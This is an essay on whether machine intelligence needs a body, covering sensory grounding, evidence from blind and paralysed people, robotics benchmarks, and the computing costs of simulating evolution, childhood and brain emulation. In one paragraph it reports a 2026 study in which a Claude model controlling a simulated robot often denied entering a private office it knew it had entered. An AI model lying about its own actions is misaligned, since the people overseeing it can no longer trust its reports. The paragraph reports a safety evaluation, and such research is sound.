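Alan Turing expected his child machine to have no legs, but he didn't think this mattered much. Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind at 19 months, had shown that a pupil can be educated as long as pupil and teacher can communicate in both directions. But at the end of his 1950 paper, Turing suggested trying two approaches. One began with an abstract activity such as chess, and the other gave the machine the best sense organs money could buy and taught it English.

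Keller is a weak example of a mind without senses. David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, points out in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) that she could touch, smell, taste and feel her own body, and that she had seen and heard as a baby. He thinks it very likely that a human with no senses from birth would never learn to think. But he regards this as a fact about human biology, and argues that thought in general doesn't depend on sensing.

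Chalmers asks his readers to imagine a "pure thinker", a being that has never sensed anything and can't even form mental images. It might begin with arithmetic and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Such a being seems conceivable, so he considers it possible unless something about the nature of thought rules it out. He looks for such an obstacle in the views of philosophers and scientists who hold that concepts are made of sensory experience, or that thinking depends on the environment, tools, the body or action. In each case he finds good support for the claim that some thinking works this way, but not for the claim that all of it must.

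A pure thinker couldn't fully grasp "red", "loud" or "painful", or know how to ride a bicycle, and it might understand space only as mathematics. Language would fill many other gaps in its knowledge. If it could read and write, it could learn about water or Barack Obama much as people learn about places they have never visited.

Chalmers's argument counters the claim that a machine without senses can't think, even in principle. It does little to explain how a newborn learner would get started, because the thinker he imagines already has concepts such as number and cause. A language model gets its concepts from text written by people with bodies, so it relies on their experience secondhand. A brain-like learner could do the same only if its learning method works on text from the start.

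### Heylighen's closed box

Chalmers suggested in 2010 that cautious researchers could develop AI in a sealed simulated world. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen replied in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) that no closed system could become superintelligent. In his view, intelligence develops through constant interaction with an environment that surprises and corrects the learner. A sealed simulation contains only what its makers put into it, so a mind inside could become expert in that world while remaining ignorant of ours. He expected superintelligence to emerge from people and computers working together over the internet.

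Mathematics and board games are exceptions, because a learner can check its own results. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero began with only the rules of chess, played against itself, and overtook the best existing chess program within hours. Heylighen's argument is much stronger for medicine or engineering, where a plausible idea can turn out to be wrong for reasons that no simulation includes. But a system can discover such errors by reading the results of experiments that people or laboratory machines run. His argument therefore shows that a superintelligence would need information from outside, a much weaker requirement than having its own body.

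### Would a robot body be enough?

Some critics argue that a robot body would not solve the problem. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger argues that algorithms can't be agents even when they control robots. He starts from the way living cells make themselves. A cell produces proteins that build and repair it, and those proteins allow it to produce more. Staying alive is therefore a goal that nobody gave it. A program gets its goals, data and hardware from people, and engineers deliberately keep its software separate from the machine it runs on.

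Jaeger defines general intelligence by seven abilities. He accepts that algorithms can reason, solve problems and learn, at least as far as these abilities can be formalized. He denies that they can use common sense, set their own goals, handle poorly defined situations or create new ways of representing what they know. He calls artificial superintelligence a myth, and predicts that if AGI ever arrives, it will come from a biology laboratory.

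But Jaeger also allows that algorithms may outperform people at particular tasks, so much of the disagreement is about words. A machine that did nearly all intellectual work better than the best humans would be superintelligent by the definition used here, even if all its goals came from its training and Jaeger called its work mimicry. His claims about ability are easier to test, and later evidence counts against them. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at the ARC-AGI-3 games, whose goals it had to discover. Those games are much simpler than life, but a system that couldn't deal with an undefined problem should have failed them.

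Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, also take living things as their model but come to a different conclusion. They see no difference in principle between choosing a movement and choosing a word. A robot can gather its own data by moving, which may make learning more efficient, but a program could learn the same things from a large enough data set. In their view, an animal is distinctive because it keeps its body in working order and can change what that body senses and does. A telephone has nothing to protect because running out of battery does it no lasting harm.

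Beaulieu and Kriegman cite an experiment by the cyberneticist Gordon Pask, who grew metal threads in a chemical solution. He supplied more current to the circuits that responded usefully to sound, and the threads developed a sensitivity to vibration that nobody had designed. This is an intriguing way to make a new sense organ, but the experiment is very far from showing that general intelligence depends on such a process. If Beaulieu and Kriegman are right, though, a company that buys humanoid robots to make its AI more intelligent is paying for the wrong feature, because a program with no physical body could be more embodied, in their sense, than a robot that walks and talks.

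### People who lose the use of their bodies

Adults can keep their intelligence after losing nearly all movement. Stephen Hawking was diagnosed with motor neurone disease at 21 and did most of his important work in physics afterwards. Caroline Schnakers and colleagues (2008) tested ten people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but can move little except their eyes. Those with only brainstem injuries had largely normal cognitive abilities, and damage elsewhere in the brain seemed to explain the others' cognitive problems.

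These cases are very weak evidence about whether intelligence needs a body to develop. Hawking had used his body for two decades before his illness, and by then he understood space, objects and other people. An experience can be essential while an ability is forming and unnecessary later, as with the critical period in cats' vision.

The evidence from paralysis is encouraging for whole brain emulation, because a copied adult would already have had a childhood. The copy would probably still need something to see and hear. At McGill University in the 1950s, William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott paid 22 students to lie in bed with translucent goggles over their eyes and cuffs over their hands. Few would stay more than two or three days. The students had trouble concentrating, and some hallucinated. Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe (1964) produced some similar effects in an ordinary room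 by leading volunteers to expect them, so the lack of stimulation was perhaps only part of the cause. Participants in both experiments kept most of their bodily sensations, so nobody knows how an adult mind would cope with none.

### What blind people know about colour

People born blind show how much someone can learn about a sense without having it. Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) asked 20 of them to sort animals by size, shape, skin texture and colour, and compared their answers with those of sighted people. The groups largely agreed about everything except colour. Sighted people find an animal's colour easier to describe than its shape or texture, so if blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. They seem instead to have worked out an animal's appearance from other facts, such as what kind of animal it is and where it lives.

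Kim, Bedny and colleagues (2021) found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs are red. But both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to have the same colour, and did not expect this of two cars. The two groups also reasoned similarly about invented objects and gave similar explanations. Conversation had evidently taught the blind participants how colour works better than it had taught them the colours of particular things.

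Blind people may lack something that sighted people have when they think of red. But they can reason about colour, talk about it and predict it, and an intelligent machine would mostly need those abilities. A language model is a more extreme case because it may have no senses at all.

### What text can teach about a flower

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem in 1990. If a system defines each word only by other words, it is unclear how any of them comes to mean something in the world. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested what models had learned despite this problem. It compared ratings of about 4,400 words by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini with ratings from thousands of people.

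The researchers first measured how closely one person's ratings matched another's. They then checked whether each model matched people clearly less closely than that. The table shows how often the models were not clearly worse.

| Kind of feature | Example | Comparisons where the model did about as well as a person |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | How exciting or calming is "flower"? | 16 of 28 |
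| Sensory | How much do people experience "flower" by smell? | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | How much do people experience "flower" through actions of the torso? | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 had all six successes in the bottom two rows. Unlike GPT-3.5, it had trained on images, and it improved most on features that people associate with sight. How strongly people associate a feature with sight explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5. For Gemini, which had also trained on images, it explained 26% of the variation in improvement over PaLM. This suggests that training on images helped, but the newer models differed from the older ones in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. Models did worst on movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because people seldom describe their movements in words, or because understanding movement depends more on having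 a body.

A model's poor ratings also don't prove that it lacks the knowledge. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) cites a study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's answers. The model may already have had much of the information and needed to learn how people use the scale.

Newer models show a similar contrast. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked for four properties or situations that each brought to mind. They sorted the answers into categories and compared the pattern with people's. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.38, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models gave more word associations and fewer emotions or inner states than people did. Bigger models were not reliably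 closer to people, and models that could process images did not close the gap. But when the researchers asked for ratings on particular qualities, the best model came within about 0.1 of the human level.

The models therefore seem to encode much of what people know about these words, but they don't retrieve it in the same way. This difference matters for building a machine with human-like concepts, but less for superintelligence, because a mathematician doesn't need to associate "theory" with the same feelings as everyone else to do mathematics.

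For intelligence, a better test is whether grounding changes what a system can do. Ellie Pavlick's *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) proposes comparing text-only models with grounded ones, and argues that if there is no measurable difference, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters. Chalmers notes that versions of GPT-4 with and without vision got very similar scores on written exams. He also cites work by Pavlick and others in which models trained only on text arranged colours and directions in almost the same pattern as models trained on images. Harnad still says language models completely lack grounding. In *Language writ large* (2025), he suggests that some of their apparent understanding comes from regularities in human language at very large scale.

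A body looks helpful but not essential for understanding words, provided the learner has enough language to learn from. Vision seems to help most with questions about how things look. But language models read far more than any child hears, and a brain-like learner given only as much language as a child might depend much more on its senses.

### Reasoning has outrun robotics

The best evidence for embodiment comes from skilful action. Newman observed in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (September 2026) that almost all visible progress in AI was in work that can be done inside a computer. Robots appeared mostly in demonstration videos, which may show the one success in a hundred attempts. The roboticist Hans Moravec had described this imbalance in the 1980s, when computers could already play good draughts but lacked the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

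The gap has since narrowed quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot-control tests. On five tests tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in three months. Precision tasks also began to improve after a year without measurable progress. But Playground reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. It published these results on 23 November, three days after Levent Alpöge announced Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams reports that on the day of that announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also presented a result on the equations of fluid flow that went beyond one OpenAI had released in September.

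The two best systems in Playground's ranking are general language models, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. They have trained on images as well as text, but their early training did not involve a body. If controlling a robot required early bodily experience, they should not have ranked so high. They learned to reason first and are learning to move afterwards, which is nearly the reverse of what Brooks recommended. However, they learned from a huge record left by people who could already move, so Brooks could still be right about a learner that starts without such a record.

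An AI model that knows how to act well in a situation can still act badly when it controls a body. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios, but as robots they often misunderstood their surroundings. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office when it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so these rates don't show how often the models would fail in normal use. Bringing the knife was probably a failure of perception, because the models could recognise the danger when they read about it, but the denial is harder to explain that way.

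It is still uncertain how much practice a capable mind needs in a new body. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces a test of this. A language model controls a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks, with five practice attempts at each. The model can keep only the notes and code it wrote, and then has to do the task in ten new scenes with changes to the room, the lighting and some details. A person borrowing an unfamiliar tool would also get only a few tries, but would already have a lifetime of experience using their hands.

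## What would a simulated body, world and childhood cost?

A robot in the real world can break, and it gains experience no faster than a person does. Researchers therefore do much of their robot training in simulation, and a brain-like learner could grow up in simulation too. The computing power needed depends on how much of our history the simulation has to repeat. Re-running the evolution of the brain would take by far the most. Researchers who already knew the brain's learning method would only have to simulate a childhood, and an emulated adult would need only a simulated body and environment.

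### Re-running evolution

Engineers could in principle create human intelligence without understanding it, by simulating the evolution that produced it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated the computing power this would take. They assumed that each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, and multiplied the total by ten to cover all other animals. That makes 10²⁵ neurons, each of which takes between about 1 and 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to simulate, depending on the detail. They calculated that a computer would need 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, although their inputs seem to give 10³⁴ for the lower figure.

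Ajeya Cotra's evolution anchor is based on worms instead (quoted in Sempere, 2022, *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*). She assumed that our average ancestor had a nervous system like a nematode's, running at 10⁴ FLOP/s, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Over the 10¹⁶ seconds since nervous systems appeared, they would have performed 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4. At the energy efficiency of Amazon's New Carlisle site, this computation would use as much energy as Earth absorbs from sunlight in about 40,000 years. Cotra gave this anchor a 10% weight in her forecast.

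In *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, the roboticist Alan Winfield reaches a much smaller figure. He estimates that simulating and testing one creature with a human-sized brain would take 0.1 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). He then multiplies by a million to account for the number of generations, the size of the population, other species evolving alongside, and failed runs. The result is 100,000 exajoules, or nearly 200 years of humanity's energy use at the 2010 rate.

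Winfield seems to overestimate the energy needed per life and underestimate the number of lives. Running a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for thirty years would take about 1.6×10¹² joules on New Carlisle's hardware, some 60,000 times less than he allows. At that rate, a million lives would use about as much energy as the world did in one day of 2010. But a million lives is almost certainly far too few, and Winfield himself calls the number very optimistic. Shulman and Bostrom cite a rough estimate that 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth.

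Engineers could run the search more efficiently than nature did. Much of natural selection acted on contests between parasites and immune systems rather than on intelligence, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A reduction of 25 would bring Cotra's total down to 10¹⁶ FLOP, which one H100 chip could do in ten seconds. That is hard to believe if a single human upbringing takes 10²⁴ FLOP, so the largest possible reduction is probably 17 orders of magnitude. A reduction of five would still leave a search that needs two billion times as much computation as Grok 4's training.

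### Was evolution lucky?

These estimates assume that one planet's worth of evolution is enough to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that we can't infer this from our own existence, because of an observation selection effect. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life, everyone able to wonder about the odds would live on a planet where it had happened. Producing intelligence by simulated evolution could therefore require simulating a vast number of planets.

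Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, God tosses a coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you had been picked at random from all the people who exist. You would be certain to be in one of those rooms after heads but would have only a 1% chance after tails, so heads is 100 times as likely. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours tails by 100 to 1, because tails creates 100 times as many people. This cancels the evidence from your room number, so the odds are even.

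Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, since there would then be many more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, we can't infer from our own existence how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, so we have to look at other species. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved memory, visual communication and tool use independently. Crows and elephants are also clever, so these abilities probably didn't depend on a rare accident.

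But all these animals inherited a nervous system from the same ancestor, and that may have been the lucky step. The step from a crow's abilities to a person's could also have been very unlikely, since no other species on Earth has taken it. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, cite an estimate by the forecaster Ege Erdil that accounting for luck would multiply the computation needed by a million at most. His estimate relies on a particular model of how often civilisations arise. Researchers who study human brains can ignore this problem, because they start with a brain that has already evolved, however unlikely that was.

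### The world that evolution got for free

Shulman and Bostrom's estimate and Cotra's count only nervous systems. Sempere objects that an animal's neurons respond to its surroundings, so anyone re-running evolution has to simulate those too, just as a program that learns Go needs a simulated board. Winfield's formula does allow for a world, because it includes the cost of testing each creature, but he doesn't work out how much of the energy the world would use. Ahuja and Schmidt collected several attempts to estimate the missing cost:

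| What the computer simulates for a billion years | Computation |
|---|---|
| One copy of the video game Minecraft | 5×10²⁷ FLOP |
| The atmosphere, in as much detail as a supercomputer climate model | 4×10²⁹ FLOP |
| Living things and their surroundings, atom by atom | 10⁶⁰ FLOP |

The top two figures are far smaller than Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP, but 10²¹ worms would have to share that one copy of Minecraft. Giving each animal its own surroundings of that quality would take 5×10⁴⁸ FLOP, 50 million times Cotra's estimate. The atomic figure assumes one FLOP per atom per second, which Ahuja and Schmidt think is much too low. They tried to narrow the range but gave up, mainly because nobody knows how crude a world can be and still produce intelligence.

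Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best world for this purpose would closely imitate nature. Engineers could design one that rewards abstract reasoning, and programs already learn in worlds that need very little computation, such as board games and formal mathematics. Cotra also expected the learner to need more computation than its world, because programs that play video games use roughly as much as the games do. Language models give some support to this view because they learned a great deal from text, which takes almost no computation to present, though people with evolved brains wrote that text. Using real robots would avoid simulating a world, but Shulman and Bostrom calculate that important steps in evolution might then take millions of years.

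### Twenty years in two weeks

Suppose researchers already have the brain's learning method and want to give a learner twenty years of experience in two weeks. The learner would have to run about 520 times faster than a person. If a brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the learner needs about 5×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, not counting the simulation of its world. That is the peak speed of 520 H100s, and New Carlisle could run more than 1,300 such learners at once. With Carlsmith's lower and upper figures for the brain, each learner would need 5 or 52,000 H100s.

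Two weeks on 520 chips is 175,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $350,000 to $500,000 at $2 to $3 an hour, a typical rental price in 2025. Training seldom reaches half of a chip's peak speed, so $1 million is more realistic. Simulating a simple world would add little computation. Minecraft needs about 5×10¹¹ FLOP/s, so running it 520 times faster would take a quarter of one H100. Even a world that fully occupied a powerful gaming card would add only about 8% to the learner's computation.

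Steven Byrnes has also estimated that training a brain-like AI would take a couple of weeks, but his calculation in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* gives 140 days. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, used 10²³ FLOP in 14 days. Thirty years of a brain's activity would need ten times as much computation, and so would take ten times as long on the same hardware. The learner would then live about 80 times faster than a person.

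More chips speed up a single learner only if they can exchange signals quickly enough. Supercomputers in 2015 could not quite pass signals as fast as a single brain. Byrnes replies that most of the brain's connections are short. If each of 400 chips handled a cube of brain about 13.5 millimetres wide, most signals would stay inside one chip, and he calculates that traffic between chips would be roughly a thousandth of the total. He also argues that the brain's method must be easy to split among many processors, because neurons are about ten million times slower than silicon and get their results by working together in huge numbers. A 520-fold speed-up therefore seems possible, though nobody has tried it with anything like a brain.

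Researchers would probably need more than one attempt. Byrnes expects one or two full-length runs to be enough, after many smaller experiments, and notes that engineers could correct a partly trained system without restarting it. At $1 million each, even fifty failed runs would be cheap for a large AI company. But if researchers had to do the runs one after another, and each failure showed up only at the end, fifty runs would take almost two years.

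### Can ten children become one?

Instead of running one life fast, engineers could run many at ordinary speed. In two weeks, 520 copies would also gather twenty years of experience between them, and their chips would hardly need to communicate. But it would be difficult to combine what they had learned in a single mind. In the comments on his essay, Byrnes gives the example of ten copies of a system at the level of an eight-year-old. For an hour, one reads about trucks, another watches a programme on baking, and a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality. Could engineers then make one system that has learned from all ten activities, as if it had done them in turn?

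Byrnes expects most AI engineers to say that the brain's learning method would allow merging, because they train networks on many examples at once every day, and most biologists to say that it wouldn't, because brains did not evolve to merge. A reader replied that animals can't split and rejoin, so evolution could not have favored merging, and its absence in nature isn't evidence about whether the learning method would allow it.

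Experiments with ordinary networks suggest that copies of a learner could be trained separately and then merged. Brendan McMahan and colleagues (2017) trained two small networks on different data and averaged their connection strengths. The average did better than either network when both had started from the same random numbers, but badly when they had started from different ones. Copies of one learner would share a starting point. Arthur Douillard and colleagues (2023) trained eight copies of a language model on different text and merged them only once every 500 steps. The result was about as good as if the copies had shared updates at every step. But these networks learn by backpropagation, and merging may be harder with a different learning rule.

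Even perfect merging would not help with lessons that have to come in order. A child needs multiplication before exponents, and on the first day all 520 copies would be newborns learning to focus their eyes. Sam McCandlish and colleagues (2018) found a similar limit in existing systems. Adding more examples to each learning step speeds up training until the extra examples are mostly redundant. The limit was tens of thousands of examples for a standard image-recognition task and millions for the complex video game Dota 2, so a rich childhood might leave room for many copies. Byrnes is cautiously optimistic but says he doesn't know whether parallel lives would cut thirty years to fifteen or to two. A sensible plan might combine the methods by running ten copies at 52 times human speed and merging them often.

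### Teachers, robots and experiments

Some experience can't be sped up. A cup takes just as long to fall however fast the learner thinks. To a learner living at 520 times human speed, a ten-second wait for a teacher's answer would seem to last almost an hour and a half, and a two-day laboratory experiment nearly three years.

Even a small amount of such experience can take up most of the schedule. If 1% of the twenty years has to happen in real time, that part takes 73 days, and the whole childhood takes 87 days instead of 14. If 10% does, it takes more than two years. Parallel copies help, because a hundred robots can practise at once, but buying and repairing them costs money.

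Language models could replace many of the human teachers. A model that writes 100 tokens a second is about 30 times as fast as ordinary speech. In 2024 the chip maker Cerebras reported more than 2,000 tokens a second for a medium-sized model, which is just fast enough to keep up with the learner. It is harder to say how much practice must involve real objects. Byrnes thinks it very unlikely that a learner would need tens of thousands of hours with a robot, one after another (10,000 hours without a break is about 14 months). He expects it to learn nearly everything from videos, books and virtual worlds, with a little real practice at the end, and points out that people quickly learn to get around in virtual reality after a lifetime outside it. But those people are moving from a rich world to a simpler one, and the learner would have to do the opposite.

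### From simulation to a real robot

Robots already learn in simulated bodies and worlds. A physics simulator such as MuJoCo, which DeepMind bought in 2021 and made free to use, calculates the forces on each part of a robot and advances the scene by a few thousandths of a second at a time. Nikita Rudin and colleagues (2021) used Nvidia's Isaac Gym to simulate thousands of four-legged robots on one graphics card. The robots learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty, and the skill worked on a real robot. This speed comes from running thousands of simulations in parallel, so it helps much more with simulating many lives at once than with speeding up a single life.

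Advertised speeds also need checking. The makers of Genesis, a simulator released in December 2024, said it could run a robot arm 430,000 times faster than real time. Stone Tao, a robotics researcher, found that the arm in that test hardly moved, and that Genesis was up to ten times slower than existing simulators on realistic tasks.

Robots that work well in simulation often fail in reality, a problem known as the reality gap. Winfield, who has long written and used simulators, says that each extra 1% of accuracy takes far more than 1% extra computing and programming. Walking on hard ground is fairly easy to simulate, but cloth, liquids and the friction between a fingertip and a wet glass are much harder. A learner may also discover mistakes in the simulation and rely on them, and a child raised there would take them for laws of nature. When OpenAI trained programs to play hide-and-seek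 in 2019, some of them learned to "surf" across the room on top of a box, because the simulator let them push the box while standing on it.

Engineers narrow the gap between simulation and reality by varying the simulation. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's Cube while randomly changing the cube's size, the friction and many other details, so that the real world would seem like one more variation. The hand could then work with a real cube, but it completed only 20% of attempts from the hardest starting positions. Its training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience, all of it spent learning to use the fingers, because an ordinary program worked out which moves to make.

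Adding some real data helps a lot. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) trained a racing drone called Swift for under an hour in a simulator corrected with measurements from real flights. It won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, but it depended on the course looking much as it had during training. Both projects suggest that simulation can provide most of the training for a single skill. A child learns thousands of skills, and nobody has measured how well a mind raised entirely in simulation would cope in a real kitchen.

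### Worlds that a network invents

Building a whole world by hand is slow and expensive, so several laboratories train networks to generate worlds instead. Such a network, called a world model, learns from video to predict what a viewer would see after a given action. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) introduced *Genie 3*, a DeepMind system that turns a written description into a place one can move around in. It produces 24 frames a second, and its memory of what it has shown lasts about a minute. In their tests, SIMA, a DeepMind program that follows instructions in virtual worlds, pursued goals in the places Genie 3 generated.

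Google has developed the system quickly. It opened the system to paying subscribers in the United States in January (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). On 27 October it announced a successor, Genie 4, with sound, better physics and more natural human movement (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*), and it opened that to subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). A session can now last about two minutes, up from one, according to gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026).

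The waking hours of a twenty-year childhood would fill about 3.5 million sessions of that length, and the learner's home would have to stay the same throughout. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* that Google admits objects and details can drift over time, and gives the example of a castle that has an extra tower when the visitor returns. A baby raised in such a world might never learn that objects stay as they are when out of sight. Genie 3's developers also listed two other limitations, a narrow range of actions and difficulty in modelling several independent characters together. The second is serious for an upbringing because children learn so much from other people.

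These worlds are also hard to speed up. For a learner living 520 times faster than a person, Genie would have to produce about 12,500 frames a second, and extra chips can't generate them all at once because each frame depends on the ones before it. Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues presented in 2025, needs an H100 to run its learned version of Minecraft in real time, roughly 2,000 times the computing power the game itself needs. At that rate, running the world would take about as much computing power as running the learner.

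Dreamer 4 also shows that a program can learn in an invented world. It learned to predict a game from recordings of people playing, then practised only within those predictions. It could then find diamonds in the real game, a task that takes thousands of actions in the right order, though it succeeded in under 1% of attempts. Small errors in a learned world matter more in a task of many minutes than in one of a few seconds, so longer childhood lessons would probably need more reliable models.

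### What practice costs AI companies

AI companies already spend far more on training environments than the computation for one childhood would cost. *The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year, which is more than a thousand times the $1 million estimate for running a learner. Most of these environments are copies of websites, office programs and software projects, with tasks for a model to attempt and an automatic way to mark the result. They don't simulate physics. Much of the money pays people to design tasks and check that the marking is fair.

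A brain-like learner might need fewer tasks, since it would not have to attempt each one hundreds of times. But it would need much more variety than an office program can offer. Video game budgets give a rough idea of what it costs to build a world by hand. Publishers told Britain's competition regulator in 2023 that big games in development had budgets of $200 million or more. Such a game might keep a player interested for 100 hours, whereas twenty years contain about 117,000 waking hours. The cost wouldn't rise a thousandfold, because much of childhood is repetition and engineers can reuse houses, streets and objects. Still, building a good world could easily cost hundreds of times as much as running a learner in it. Any number of learners could then use the same world.

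### A body for an adult copy

Simulating a world for an emulated adult would take very little computation compared with running its brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human brain requires 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and a world that fully occupied a gaming card would add less than 0.001% to that. The emulation could run at normal speed and would not need to be taught. The difficulty is giving the brain the signals it would normally receive from a body.

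The most detailed simulated bodies are of small animals. NeuroMechFly (Victor Lobato-Rios and colleagues, 2022) copies the shape and joints of a fruit fly from an X-ray scan. A second version (Sibo Wang-Chen and colleagues, 2024) added compound eyes, a sense of smell and sticky feet for climbing. Eon Systems used it as the body for its simulated fly. The virtual rodent, a simulated rat, has contributed more to neuroscience. Diego Aldarondo and colleagues (2024) trained an artificial network to make its body copy movements recorded from real rats. The network's activity then predicted activity in two movement areas of the real rats' brains better than measurements of the rats' own movements did. This is a good sign that realistic physics helps a controller develop realistically, even though the network didn't copy a rat's wiring.

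These bodies leave out most of what happens inside an animal. Motors usually turn the joints instead of muscles, and a few contact sensors replace the skin. The bodies have no stomach, heartbeat or hormones. Some human models do include muscles. MyoSuite, which Vittorio Caggiano and colleagues released in 2022, has a hand moved by 39 simulated muscles, but it has no blood supply or glands either.

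An emulation might not need the missing organs. Organs affect the brain only through nerve signals and chemicals in the blood, which engineers could supply from measurements. For example, the stress hormone cortisol normally peaks in the morning and falls during the day, and a program could reproduce that curve without simulating the glands that make it. But a fixed curve wouldn't rise when something frightened the emulation. Engineers would have to find out which hormonal responses a person can do without, and the wrong hormones might make the emulation ill or depressed in ways that are hard to diagnose.

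Poor touch would probably be less of a problem for intellectual work. Ian Waterman lost all sense of touch and position below the neck at 19, after an illness damaged his nerves. At first he couldn't sit up. Over many months he learned to control his limbs by watching them, and he later lived independently and held a job. An emulation with a numb body might be just as clumsy at first, but it could still read, talk and work at a simulated desk.

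## Would a human-like design go beyond the human level?

An emulated scientist at a simulated desk would be about as good as the original, which is well short of superintelligence. Closing the gap might take a few months of engineering, or it might need a second discovery as large as the one that made the emulation possible.

The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises three kinds of superintelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in a 2014 book. A speed superintelligence can do what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, just as people can do work that no other animal can, and it need not be faster than a person. Bostrom thinks any of the three could eventually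 create the other two.

### What copies and faster chips would provide

Faster hardware would let a copied mind think faster, and more hardware would let more copies run at once. Neither requires anyone to understand how the mind works. Ten thousand experts working for ten years, the low end of the standard that Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence, would do 100,000 years of work. A superintelligence should need no more than about a year to beat them. Amazon's New Carlisle data centre could run about 700,000 brain-like minds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, and together they could do that much work in under two months. If each mind needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the work would take 14 years. Emulations would need more than 1,400 years, because each requires 10,000 to 40,000 chips and New Carlisle could run at most 70 of them.

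Hours of work are a poor measure of results, though. Someone who thinks ten times faster can find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching separately will find it only a little sooner than one. Human groups do well partly because their members know different things, whereas a million copies of one person would start with the same blind spots. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question whether nearly identical AIs can gain as much from working together as people do. Engineers could at least train each copy in a different field.

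Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence. The novelist Vernor Vinge had made a similar point in 1993 by asking whether a dog's mind, running fast enough to live a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. It probably wouldn't, but people differ from dogs in how much knowledge they pass on. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that nobody in 1517 could have recognised the design of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because it depends on a relation between temperature and pressure that was still unknown. People with no better minds discovered that relation within five centuries. A society of fast copies might therefore do things that look to us like the work of a superior kind of mind, even if no copy were cleverer than a person.

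### Extendible methods

Making the mind itself better is a different problem. Chalmers calls a method of creating intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but he points out that it isn't extendible, since getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. He doubts that emulation is extendible either. Once an emulation is accurate, more accuracy only makes it more like the original person. Machine learning should be extendible, because engineers can improve the algorithm or let it learn for longer. Brain-like AGI is a form of machine learning, so by this test it is a more promising way than emulation to go beyond the human level.

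Chalmers thinks emulation could still help indirectly. Emulated researchers on fast hardware might find an extendible method, or engineers might learn to modify the emulations. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) accepts that the first emulation would bring some quick gains, since its makers could simplify the neurons to make it run faster or copy a wider range of people. But he sees no reason to think such gains would continue to superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom also expected diminishing returns.

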